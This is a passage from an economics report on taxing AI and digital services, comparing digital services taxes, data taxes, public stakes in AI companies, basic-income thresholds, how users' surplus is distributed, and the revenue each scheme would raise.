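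A tax on revenue also does little damage if serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Suppose advertisers buy 100 − 10p advertisements a day at a price of p dollars. If showing an advertisement costs the platform nothing, its most profitable price is $5, and a 3% tax does not change that, because the tax takes the same share of revenue at every price. If each advertisement costs the platform $2, the most profitable price is $6.00 without the tax and $6.03 with it. Advertisers then pay part of the tax through the higher price. Users may benefit, since advertisers buy fewer advertisements at that price.

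This argument fits chatbots less well than search engines, because every answer uses a noticeable amount of computing. The 90 cents also has to pay for the research behind the product. Cui and Hashimzade acknowledge that a revenue tax can discourage such investment, as royalties can discourage drilling. This is one reason to keep the rate low.

### How the tax adds up along a chain

Cole, an economist at the Tax Foundation, objects that a DST taxes the same money several times. In his example, an online travel agency earns €200 for filling a guesthouse in the French Alps. It pays €25 to a search engine for advertising and €20 to a "retargeting" agency, which shows advertisements to people who looked but did not book. The retargeting agency pays €15 of that to a social media platform.

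| Company | Revenue | Profit before the tax | 3% DST | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | €200 | €10.00 | €6.00 | 60% |
| Search engine | €25 | €5.00 | €0.75 | 15% |
| Retargeting agency | €20 | €1.00 | €0.60 | 60% |
| Social media platform | €15 | €3.75 | €0.45 | 12% |
| Total | €260 | €19.75 | €7.80 | 39.5% |

The figures are invented, and the example assumes that all four companies are large enough to owe the tax. Repeated taxation is the smaller part of the problem in this example, adding €1.80 by taxing €60 of payments between the companies again. If France taxed only the €200 that the travel agency receives, the tax would still be €6. That is 30% of the companies' combined profit, because they keep only about 10% of the €200 as profit.

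The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. A DST comes close to a tax on rent when a platform has high margins and low running costs, but it can take most of the profit from a business with thin margins. In the three-user example, the provider makes a surplus of $1.50 on $4.50 of revenue, so the 13.5-cent tax takes 9% of the surplus. If computing cost $1.45 per user instead of $1, the surplus would be 15 cents and the tax would take 90% of it.

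The extra €1.80 does put specialists at a disadvantage, because a company that owned all four businesses would not owe it. A token tax on businesses would have the same effect. If a government extended the DST to AI services, an app developer that buys access to another company's model would face the same disadvantage against a company that uses its own. Cole therefore prefers VAT, which businesses can reclaim.

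### Data taxes

Some providers collect users' conversations and use them to improve their models before earning much from those users. A data tax would charge companies when they collect data, based on the amount collected. New York state legislators introduced bills for such a tax in 2021. Parsons (2025), in *Defining the goal of a data tax*, argues that supporters of a data tax have two aims, which call for different designs.

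One aim of a data tax is to reduce data collection because it harms people, for example by invading their privacy or making them easier to manipulate. Like a pollution tax, it makes companies pay for harm they would otherwise ignore, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. The other aim is to raise money from something valuable that income tax misses. Data helps a company predict and influence what people do, but the company may not earn income from this for years, or may book the income in another country. A data tax collects money immediately, in the country where the users live, even from a company that reports a loss.

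Suppose a chatbot company has three users, and storing each user's conversations is worth 40 cents a month to it. A monthly tax of 30 cents for each user whose conversations it stores would raise 90 cents, and the company would keep storing everything. A tax of 50 cents would make it stop, which would protect the users' privacy but raise nothing. With millions of users whose data differs in value, most tax rates would raise some revenue and reduce storage somewhat, but the rate that raises the most money would rarely be the one that best limits the harm to privacy.

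Charging by volume avoids the dispute over the value of data that complicates Italy's VAT claim. But volume may not reflect value, which is also a weakness of the bit tax. A long conversation about crosswords may be worth less to a company than one line about a user's plans to buy a car. Parsons also notes that companies may try to earn more from users to pay the tax. For a free chatbot, that could mean more advertisements or a new fee.

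### Profits, rents and windfalls

A tax on profit avoids the problem of thin margins, but it raises nothing from companies that make losses, as many AI companies do. Losses are common among platforms. Cui and Hashimzade point out that a company can lose money for years while it builds a market position that will later bring monopoly profits. Many countries let companies deduct past losses from later profits, so tax revenue may stay low for some time after the losses end.

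A rent tax lets a company deduct everything it invests plus a normal return, then taxes the rest at a higher rate than an ordinary profit tax would. In principle, this avoids discouraging investment only if the government also shares the losses. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion to train a model that is equally likely to bring in $18 billion or $4 billion. Before tax, the company would either gain $8 billion or lose $6 billion, for an average gain of $1 billion.

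| 50% rent tax | If the model succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | +$8 billion | −$6 billion | +$1 billion |
| Government refunds half of losses | +$4 billion | −$3 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| No refund | +$4 billion | −$6 billion | −$1 billion |

The investment is still worth making with refunds, but without them the company would drop a worthwhile project. Cui and Hashimzade observe that few countries are willing to compensate businesses for final losses, and voters would probably dislike sending $3 billion to an AI company whose model had failed. Countries still use royalties and DSTs partly because the better tax is so hard to put into practice.

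A windfall clause is a promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. For example, a company might promise half of any annual profit above $1 trillion, so it would owe $100 billion on a profit of $1.2 trillion. Because the promise costs almost nothing today, a company may accept it more readily than a tax. But a government cannot count on the money, because the clause pays out only if a single company becomes extraordinarily profitable, and that company would then have a strong incentive to challenge the promise in court or move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed it.

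### Public shares in AI companies

Shares give a government something valuable even before the companies earn profits, because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. The stock would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion at current share values, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

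Sanders's proposed tax, payable in shares, would apply to companies with more than $200 million in sales from AI models, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful.

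Other proposals are vaguer. Trump said in June that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, but Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares towards Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

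OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies and the government would pay into, with the returns going directly to citizens. In its policy paper, OpenAI also supports higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and automated labor but gives no rates, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reports that the company had discussed giving the government shares. Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

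How much each person receives depends on the size of the stake. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion. Paying out 5% of that stake each year would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $7. A 5% payout from Sanders's $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each.

It is much less clear where the $350 billion would come from. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill forbids the fund to sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, while acknowledging that many AI companies are not profitable. Private investors would own the other half of the companies, so total dividends would have to be $700 billion a year. If the companies paid only 1% of their value in dividends, each American would get about $200. The fund would receive cash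 only when the companies distributed it, so in the early years it would have much the same problem as a profit tax.

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose article Sanders cited, would let such a fund borrow against its shares. That would bring in cash sooner, but the public would still owe the lenders if share prices fell. The public would also bear half of any fall in the shares' value, although Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but a 40% fall in prices would cut a 5% payout from about $1,000 to about $600 a person.

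Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* argues that the profits from AI may go to chip makers or to companies that use AI, and that much of the benefit may go to consumers, as it did with earlier digital services. If most of it goes to consumers, a fund that owned half of the AI companies would receive little. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 2.2% of the gains from their innovations, so a fund that owned half of every innovating company would have received 1.1%. Windfall Trust also warns that investors may leave if they expect the government to take shares again, which would further reduce what the fund receives.

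### Competition moves the gain out of reach

The provider's profit from the three users' chatbot depends heavily on the price. Serving each user costs $1 a month. Suppose competition keeps the chatbot free, and advertising brings in $1.50 a month per user. A provider with some market power might instead charge $20 a month and drop the advertising. A monopolist that knew its customers well would charge $300 a month, because even though only the carer would pay that much, it would bring in more than any lower price.

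| Monthly price | Users' surplus | Provider's surplus | 25% profit tax | Half the surplus, for a public owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $317 | $1.50 | $0.38 | $0.75 |
| $20 | $280 | $19.00 | $4.75 | $9.50 |
| $300 | $0 | $299.00 | $74.75 | $149.50 |

Tax revenue is about 200 times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, but the users are $317 worse off in total. If the government owned half of the monopolist and divided its $149.50 share equally among the users, each would get about $50. The retired man and the student would then be better off than they were with the free chatbot, but the carer would still be $250 worse off.

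Users are now mostly near the top of the table. Card records suggest that subscribers see the main AI services as close substitutes, so a provider that raises its price loses customers quickly. This is good for users, but it is also the main reason to expect disappointing revenue from taxing providers or owning a stake in them.

One advantage of market power is that a government can tax the provider with less of the burden falling on users. A monopolist that already charges the carer the full $300 cannot pass a tax on to her, because she would leave at $301. Providers in a competitive market have little profit to absorb the tax, so most of a tax on their revenue eventually reaches users through higher prices or lower usage limits.

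### Nayebi's threshold for a basic income

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to pay for a basic income. The payment is $1,000 a month for every American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. To make the test hard, he assumes that AI creates no new jobs. The budget balances when

basic income as a share of GDP = Θ × (1 − c) × R

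Here R is the share of GDP that goes to owners of capital, Θ is the part of that income the public receives, and c is the part that operating costs use up. As AI makes automated work more productive, R rises. If γ stands for the productivity of automated work compared with its level before AI, the threshold is

γ* = [basic income share / (Θ × (1 − c) × R₀)]^σ

where R₀ is capital's share before AI, about 14% with Nayebi's figures, and σ is 0.66, a measure of how easily the economy can switch between automated and human work. He sets Θ at 14.5%, close to the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, and c at about 60%. The threshold is then between five and six. Depending on how fast AI improves, it would arrive between 2028 and 2052.

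Those figures cannot all be right. With Θ at 14.5% and c at 60%, the public receives 5.8% of capital income, which would pay for only about half of the basic income even if capital income were the whole of GDP. The formula produces a threshold between five and six only because it does not cap R at 100% of GDP, and R is about 190% of GDP at the threshold.

With costs at 60%, the public would need at least 27.5% of capital income to fund this basic income. A public share of one-third would lower the threshold to about three, but capital would have to receive more than 80% of GDP. In the model, today's profit tax rates could not fund the basic income from capital income alone, however capable AI became.

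Nayebi also finds that the threshold rises with competition, mostly between one company and about five. The direction makes sense because competition leaves less profit to tax, but the size of the effect is implausible. His formula treats the profit margin on AI as a share of all output, so five equal companies would together earn 20% of GDP in pure profit, and a monopolist would earn 100%. If AI sales were a tenth of GDP, the same 20% margin would give the five companies 2% of GDP.

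The threshold also leaves out users' losses from high prices. In the example with three users, a government that considered only whether it could afford its payments would choose the $300 price.

### Suppliers that charge in two ways

Businesses that buy AI are in a similar position to the carer. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist, which can charge each firm an access fee and a fee for each unit it uses. A firm buys AI only if it makes at least as much profit as it would without it, and the monopolist usually raises its fees until the firm's profit would be the same either way.

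Suppose an accounting firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year and AI saves it $30 on each. The AI supplier could capture all of the savings by charging $30 a return, $30,000 a year for access, or a mix of the two. If the government caps the usage fee at $10 a return, the supplier can add a $20,000 access fee, and the firm still keeps none of the savings. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator has to limit both fees.

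A usage fee raises the cost of each return and therefore the price clients pay, while an access fee makes it harder for small firms to survive because they pay as much as large ones. In the model, if the access fee equals a firm's other fixed costs, the industry supports half as many firms at the same level of national income. If the industry receives 30% of household spending and its products are about as similar as is typical (an elasticity of 4), the lost variety alone makes people about 7% worse off.

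AI can push some workers into other jobs, where their wages fall, while the supplier's high fees keep prices from falling enough to compensate. Because the supplier is foreign, its profits leave the country. This result comes from a deliberately simple model with one supplier, so it describes a danger rather than the current market, where several companies compete and some release their models for free.

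A country that imports AI can rarely own the supplier, and its profit tax misses income that the supplier books elsewhere. A digital services tax (DST) on AI fees would recover some of it. If the supplier already charges as much as firms will pay, it would have to absorb most of the tax. The French DST would not recover this income because it covers advertising and intermediation, not sales of AI to businesses.

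Athey and Scott Morton add that when a few people own the AI industry, their wealth may give them enough political influence to prevent taxes that would redistribute that wealth. If that is right, a government that tolerates monopoly in order to tax it later may be unable to do so.

### Whether a public owner would tolerate high prices

A government with shares in an AI company earns more when the company charges more. So does a government with a profit tax. If t is the tax rate and s is the public's share of the company, the government's part of each extra dollar of profit is

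t + s × (1 − t)

With a 25% tax and no shares, the government receives 25 cents of each dollar of profit. A 5% stake changes its financial interest very little, raising the amount to about 29 cents. A 50% stake, on the scale of Sanders's bill, more than doubles it to 62.5 cents.

Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a merger would let the company charge $25 without losing customers. Users would lose $50 million a month. If the government taxed the company at 25% and owned half its shares, it would gain about $31 million of that, and private shareholders would gain the rest. A finance ministry that considered only its own revenue would welcome the merger, but a government that gave equal weight to users would see no overall gain to justify the risk of losing customers.

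Exports make the temptation stronger. If half of those users live abroad, the government's own citizens lose $25 million while its treasury gains $31 million. Even a government that cared about all its citizens could then favor the higher price. An American fund could therefore make AI more expensive for people in countries that receive nothing from the fund.

The conflict extends beyond prices. The libertarian policy analyst Tad DeHaven, whom Leddy quotes, points out that the government also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. Windfall Trust notes that a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favor it over its competitors. If the government held equal stakes in all the large AI companies, officials would no longer have that reason, but they would still have a reason to protect the whole group from new entrants.

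A broader fund would help more. If it also owned shares in accounting firms, hospitals and retailers, it would gain little from a higher AI fee, which would raise the AI company's profit but lower its customers' profits. It would also depend less on a guess about which companies will profit from AI. But diversification does not protect people who buy AI for themselves, because a fund cannot own shares in a person such as the carer. The Sanders bill would also prevent diversification, since its fund would hold only shares in AI companies and could not sell them.

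Under the bill, the fund's annual payment depends on the market value of AI shares, so an antitrust case that cut their value by a fifth would cost each American about $200 a year. Voters might then oppose a case that would benefit them as users of AI. A government could make payments depend less on current share values by averaging those values over many years or by promising a fixed payment from general taxation, though taxpayers would then have to cover any shortfall.

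The commission in Sanders's bill could use its votes to demand low prices or to protect the dividend. A law could bar the commission from voting for higher prices or against competition, and leave mergers and price rules to an agency whose budget does not depend on the fund. That agency would still answer to politicians who want the dividend to grow, so the law would also need to protect its independence.

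The fund could also be required to publish an estimate of users' surplus next to its financial return. In the example with three users, raising the price from zero to $300 increases the public owner's half of the provider's surplus from 75 cents to $149.50 a month. A board that reported only those two figures would appear to have done very well, even though users' surplus had fallen by $317.

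## Who receives the surplus and what redistribution must still pay for

Taxes and public ownership capture only a small part of what users gain from AI. That matters less if the gain already goes to the people a government would want to help. The government could then leave the surplus with users and reserve its money for the people whom AI makes poorer.

### The case for leaving the surplus alone

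A free chatbot is a benefit in kind that anyone with an internet connection can use, without an official deciding who deserves it. Taxing it would shrink that benefit. The flat $10 monthly charge considered earlier, for example, would drive away about 56 million users.

DeLong (2026) thinks the productivity gains of the past generation have mostly spread across users, although people often assume that such gains go mainly to producers. His evidence is Paul Krugman's comparison of the United States and the Netherlands. Productivity has grown much faster in the United States, yet output per hour is now about the same in both countries. Projecting the growth rates backwards would make Dutch workers 25% more productive than Americans a generation ago, which DeLong rejects. The puzzle goes away if much of the American growth took the form of better and cheaper technology, which Dutch buyers enjoyed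 too.

Egan and colleagues similarly think competition among AI providers will let consumers keep a large share of the surplus, unless one provider's models become much better than the rest. But both arguments concern the split between producers and users. Even if the users' total is large, it can still go to a small number of them.

### How unevenly users gain

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so they get no direct benefit from them. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses household internet browsing records to show that adoption is lower among poorer and older households, and warns of a lasting "Generative AI Divide".

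The surplus is also very concentrated among users. On the curve that fits the March 2026 valuation survey, the half of users with the lowest valuations receive about 1% of the total, or $2 to $3 a month each. The 12% who refused $500 account for almost half of it, even if one ignores any value above $500. If people who don't use AI are included, roughly three-quarters of adults share about 1% of the surplus.

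Some of those refusals may not be genuine valuations. Excluding them would make the surplus more evenly distributed but much smaller, so this survey cannot support the claim that the surplus is both very large and widely shared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate how the median valuation differs between groups of users, other things equal:

| Comparison | Difference in median monthly valuation |
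|---|---|
| Regular users and infrequent users | $36.90 higher |
| Asian users and white users | $19.40 higher |
| Men and women | $9.40 higher |
| People who use AI for work and those who do not | $9.10 higher |
| Users one standard deviation older than average | $6.00 higher |

Comparing men and women with other things equal leaves out part of the difference in benefit. If men value AI more because they use it more often, they still receive the larger benefit. Women are 11 percentage points more likely than men to take the money and give up AI, and the gap falls to 7 points when the researchers account for usage. This fits with *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), which reports that men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots but that men use them more often.

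Income follows the same pattern. Users with higher incomes are significantly more likely to refuse the money, but controlling for usage halves this effect, and what remains is not statistically significant. Black users are 8 percentage points more likely than white users to refuse the money, and controlling for usage also halves this difference.

Older people are less likely to use AI, but those who use it value it more than younger users do. Perhaps older people take up a chatbot only when they have a strong reason to, as the carer did.

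Egan and colleagues find that people who earn over $200,000 are 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those who earn under $50,000. If providers reserve their best models for subscribers, more of the surplus could go to richer users.

Still, a more equal distribution of the surplus would not always be fairer. The carer gains the most because she needs the most help, while the retired man gains the least since he only wants help with crosswords.

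### Poorer users in 13 countries

Older digital services seem to spread their benefits more evenly. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries, including Mexico, Romania, Norway and Japan. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and enforced 2% of the choices. Many respondents also ranked ten services, including Facebook, Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, and the researchers used the rankings to estimate the value of the other nine from the value of Facebook.

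The median user wanted $31 a month to leave Facebook, with a range from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. The ten services together were worth $2.52 trillion a year, about 6% of the 13 countries' combined GDP. Users in poorer countries gained more relative to income. The services' value as a share of GDP per person fell by 2.1 percentage points for each extra $10,000 of GDP per person. This estimate gives more weight to countries with more Facebook users. When every country counts equally, the drop is 1.1 points and could more easily be due to chance.

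Within countries, people in poor and rich neighborhoods put similar dollar values on Facebook. Suppose one person earns $1,000 a month and another earns $5,000, and each gets $200 of monthly surplus from free services. If the surplus counts as income, the richer person has 4.3 times as much as the poorer one instead of five times. But the gap is still $4,000, and the poorer person still has only $1,000 to spend.

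Facebook's value also depends less on heavy use than AI's appears to. The heaviest third of Facebook users spent 13 times as long on it as the lightest third, but valued it only twice as highly. 81% of Facebook users refused $5, compared with about 58% of AI users on the fitted curve. The comparison is rough because the AI survey had no real money at stake.

The evidence for the equalizing effect calls for caution. The survey covered only people who already used Facebook, so it left out anyone who cannot afford a phone or a data plan. The researchers inferred wealth from where people lived, and errors in that method would make rich and poor look more alike than they are. Five of the eight researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the project. The finding is still plausible, because a free service costs everyone the same and $31 means more to a poor person. For AI, lower adoption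 among poor households counteracts this effect.

### What Krugman and Smith disagree about

Two economics writers argued in the fall of 2026 over whether ordinary Americans gain anything from AI. Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, cites a poll in which only 28% of Americans wanted AI to move ahead at full speed. He thinks one reason is that they see "hardly any of the benefits". Companies' enormous spending on AI pushes up interest rates, and about two-thirds of the cost of an AI training campus is computing equipment, most of it imported. Employment in the industry category that includes data centers has fallen since ChatGPT appeared.

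In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Noah Smith (2026) replies that Krugman underestimated the construction jobs and "basically ignored" the benefits to public finances, the wider economy and consumers. As a precedent, he cites research that found large gains to households from e-commerce and good internet access. He also recalls Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine.

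Some of the dispute is about facts. Krugman looks at spending on nonresidential construction, which has been flat, while Smith looks at the number of construction workers, which has grown. Both can be right, and neither series isolates data centers. Smith says deportations held back construction employment.

Krugman (2026) argues in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* that data centers support fewer permanent jobs than other investment would. An $8.2 billion data center employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The United States has about $700,000 of buildings and equipment per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. The comparison assumes that each dollar spent on data centers replaces a dollar of other investment.

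Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) gives some support to both Smith and Krugman on the wider economy. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that the data centers and the accompanying stock market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. The GDP gain, roughly $180 billion a year, supports Smith's view. But half of the effect comes from share prices and could disappear if they fall, and higher interest rates hold back housing, as Krugman says.

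Krugman and Smith's deeper disagreement is over what counts as a benefit. Krugman focuses on income. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026), he predicts slower wage growth and a falling share of national income for workers, though probably not mass unemployment. Smith also counts what people gain as consumers, and agrees that the long-run effect on incomes is unknown. The same student could get essay help worth $15 a month and start her career on a lower wage.

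The median user values AI at $11.48 a month, which supports Krugman's headline more than the $172 billion total does. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life", and the median valuation is close to that. But "does nothing" is wrong for heavy users like the carer.

If Krugman's forecast comes true, wages will matter more than the surplus. In a $30 trillion economy, a fall of one percentage point in workers' share of income would cost them $300 billion a year, more than the highest estimate of users' surplus given earlier. So far there is little sign of losses on that scale. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on the labor market. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but said an AI-linked employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. Young adults are also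 the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally (McClain 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

### Why surplus cannot replace a wage

Suppose AI replaces an office worker who took home $3,000 a month, and at the same time she gains a free chatbot worth $125 a month to her, about the survey's average. If $125 is the most she would have paid for it out of her old wage, a payment of

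$3,000 − $125 = $2,875 a month

would leave her as well off as before. The survey measured what people would accept to give AI up, however, and they would probably pay less. If she would pay only half or a seventh of the $125, the payment rises to $2,938 or $2,982. If she already had the chatbot before she lost her job, she needs the full $3,000.

Suppose a worker loses her salary and gains 24 free services, each worth $125 to her. Their total value equals her old wage, but she cannot use them to pay rent or sell her access to someone who values it more. She valued each service at $125 when she had a salary, and without one she could not pay that much.

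The chatbot helps with her bills only if it replaces something she used to buy or helps her earn. If she cancels a $12 grammar checker, she has $12 more for food. If she uses the chatbot to find work at $2,000 a month, her loss falls to $1,000. A government setting her benefit could reasonably take the new wage into account, but it should not deduct the other $113 of value she gets from the chatbot, because she can't spend it.

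Replacing every lost wage would be very expensive if AI displaced enough people. In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 3*, Exley multiplies the 46 million highest-paid American workers by an average income of $130,000 and gets $6 trillion a year, compared with federal revenue of $4.4 trillion. Even $280 billion of AI surplus, the top of the earlier range, is less than 5% of the $6 trillion.

The $6 trillion is an extreme case, because it assumes that all 46 million people lose their jobs and the state pays their full salaries. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $552 billion a year. Exley also argues that any such scheme would run down, because owners would keep part of the money as profit each time it circulated. That would happen only if owners never spent their profits or invested them in anything that pays someone else, and the government could not tax what they accumulated.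 His figures show that the cost depends heavily on how many people lose work and what share of their wages the government replaces, while the value of free AI barely changes it.

### Free AI in the cost-of-living index

Many governments raise pensions and benefits each year in line with a consumer price index. If statisticians counted free AI as a fall in the cost of living, those payments would rise more slowly.

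American users' surplus from AI grew by about $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.3% of the roughly $20 trillion that households spend each year. On average, households could have spent 0.3% less and been just as well off. If the prices of things people buy rise by 3%, a price index that counted the surplus would rise by 2.7%.

Suppose the retired man has a pension of $2,000 a month, and the surplus keeps growing at the same pace relative to spending:

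| | Pension with the ordinary index | Pension if the index counts free AI | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $2,060 | $2,054 | $6 |
| After 5 years | $2,319 | $2,285 | $34 |
| After 10 years | $2,688 | $2,611 | $77 |

He would pay at most $2 a month for his chatbot, so he is already worse off after one year. A pensioner who has never used AI loses just as much. The carer's father might lose $3 a month from a $1,000 disability benefit, much less than the $300 of help his daughter gets. The change works like a tax on AI surplus, except that people pay in proportion to their benefits, not their gains from AI.

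How much pensioners receive would depend heavily on whether statisticians value AI by asking people what they would pay for it or what they would accept to give it up, and that choice is disputed. If they used the first figure, and it were a seventh of the second, the pension would be only $11 a month lower after ten years.

The change would look to the government like a saving of about $3 billion in the first year for every $1 trillion of indexed benefits. Workers would also pay more tax where income tax thresholds follow the same index. Ministers could present both effects as technical improvements to the statistics.

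A serious argument for the change is that governments index pensions to protect living standards, and a pensioner who gets useful new services for free can live as well as before on slightly less money. But pensioners spend their money on rent, food and heating, and those prices have still risen by 3%. The average gain is also a poor guide to any one pensioner's gain when half of users get almost none of the benefit.

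It is easier to defend a narrower adjustment, in which the index includes only the saving when a free chatbot replaces something pensioners used to buy. Statisticians can put the rest of the surplus in a separate measure of well-being. If a government insisted on a single index, it would at least have to work in both directions, so that the index and pensions rose if providers withdrew their free versions.

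### Cash or guaranteed access

A government could also redistribute by guaranteeing access to AI, much as public libraries give everyone access to books. Whether that serves people better than cash depends mainly on what the government pays for it.

A guarantee adds little while good free versions exist. The carer would pay only $12 a month more for a paid plan than for her free one, so she would rather have the $20 it costs. The choice between a guarantee and cash becomes closer if free versions disappear and every chatbot costs $20 a month, because the retired man and the student would then go without one unless it was guaranteed.

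| | $20 in cash each | A $20 plan for each | Access at a negotiated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the retired man | $20 | $2 | $2 |
| Gain to the student | $20 | $15 | $15 |
| Gain to the carer | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Total gain | $60 | $37 | $37 |
| Cost to the government | $60 | $60 | $22 |

The carer would buy a plan anyway, so free access saves her $20. If the government paid full price, giving cash would be better. But serving one more person costs the provider only about $1 a month, which gives the government room to negotiate. The provider already makes $19 from the carer, and serving all three people would cost it $3, so it should accept any payment above $22. At that price, each dollar the government spends brings users $1.68 of benefit, compared with $1 for cash.

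This advantage applies only to things that cost little to copy. A government cannot house one more family for a dollar, so an unemployed worker who needs rent money is better off with cash. Cash is also better for people who have no use for AI. A guaranteed account doesn't help someone who lacks a computer or the confidence to use one, and some of the money might be better spent on helping people in libraries or benefit offices.

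Guaranteed access to an AI service also protects people better than cash when prices rise. If a plan goes from $20 to $40, a fixed $20 payment covers only half of it, while a right to the service still covers all of it. The law would have to define the service carefully, though, because a provider could otherwise meet its obligation with an outdated model. It would also have to keep officials from reading people's conversations and let users change providers.

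If every user had a $20 voucher that could be spent only on AI, providers would have a good reason to withdraw their free versions and collect the $20. The public would then pay for something it used to get for free. Exley describes a similar loop, in which a government taxes a service that costs almost nothing to produce and gives people the money to pay the tax. A government can avoid this by paying for access only if adequate free versions disappear, and by giving the rest of its support in cash.

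## Comparing the schemes on one budget

Suppose the US government wants to pay every adult $1,000 a year, or about $83 a month. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026) gives a figure of 269.8 million residents aged 18 and over in July 2025, so the payments would cost about $270 billion a year, excluding administrative costs.

### What four taxes would raise

American consumers spend an estimated $1.4 billion to $7 billion a year on AI subscriptions. A 10% retail tax would raise $140 million to $700 million if nobody cancelled, or 50 cents to $2.60 per adult. That amount could grow, but not to anywhere near $270 billion. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its consumers worldwide pay less than $20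 billion a year, and a 10% tax on those payments would raise less than $2 billion. Bank of America's researchers think the American consumer market could reach $75 billion a year, according to crypto.news, and at that size the tax would raise $28 per adult.

Digital advertising is a much larger base. American revenue reached $294.6 billion in 2025, up 13.9% from 2024, according to PPC Land's summary of IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026). A 5% tax would raise $14.7 billion, or $55 per adult. If the platforms bore the tax and deducted it from their profits, the 21% corporate tax would bring in $3.1 billion less, leaving a net $11.6 billion. Very little of this would be a tax on AI. ChatGPT's advertising, at about $1 billion a year worldwide, would contribute at most $50 million.

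Increasing the tax on AI providers' profits from, say, 21% to 31% would raise nothing from OpenAI today, because the company reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Company valuations give a rough idea of what the tax might raise later. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when it lists its shares (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). If the two companies eventually earned 4% of that combined value in taxable profit each year, or $106 billion, the extra ten percentage points would raise $10.6 billion a year.

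Even profitable providers might pay less than this. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out that American businesses can now deduct a machine's full cost in the year they buy it. A provider that made $10 billion before equipment costs and spent $10 billion on servers would owe nothing that year. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that the largest digital multinationals already pay tax at well below the average OECD rate. Google and Microsoft make large profits, but the tax office would have to separate their AI profits from those on search advertising and office software.

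The United States has no VAT, so Congress would have to introduce a broad consumption tax before it could add a point to it. In December 2024, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a 5% VAT on most goods and services would raise $3.4 trillion over ten years, according to the American Action Forum. *CBO's Revenue Savings Options*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, gives $3.5 trillion for a slightly later decade, or $2.3 trillion if the tax exempts more purchases. Each percentage point would therefore raise about $70 billion a year on the broad base and $46 billion on the narrow one.

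| Instrument | Base | Yearly yield | Per adult | Who bears it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% retail tax on consumer AI subscriptions | $1.4 billion to $7 billion | $0.1 billion to $0.7 billion | $0.50 to $2.60 | Subscribers | They switch to free versions |
| 5% tax on digital advertising | $295 billion | $14.7 billion | $55 | Platforms and advertisers, then shoppers | It mostly taxes things other than AI |
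| Ten extra points on AI providers' profits | Little now, perhaps $106 billion later | Little now, perhaps $10.6 billion later | Perhaps $39 later | Mainly shareholders | Losses, deductions and profits booked abroad |
| One point on a broad consumption tax | Most household spending | $70 billion | $259 | Everyone who buys taxed goods | Congress never passes a VAT, or exempts too much |

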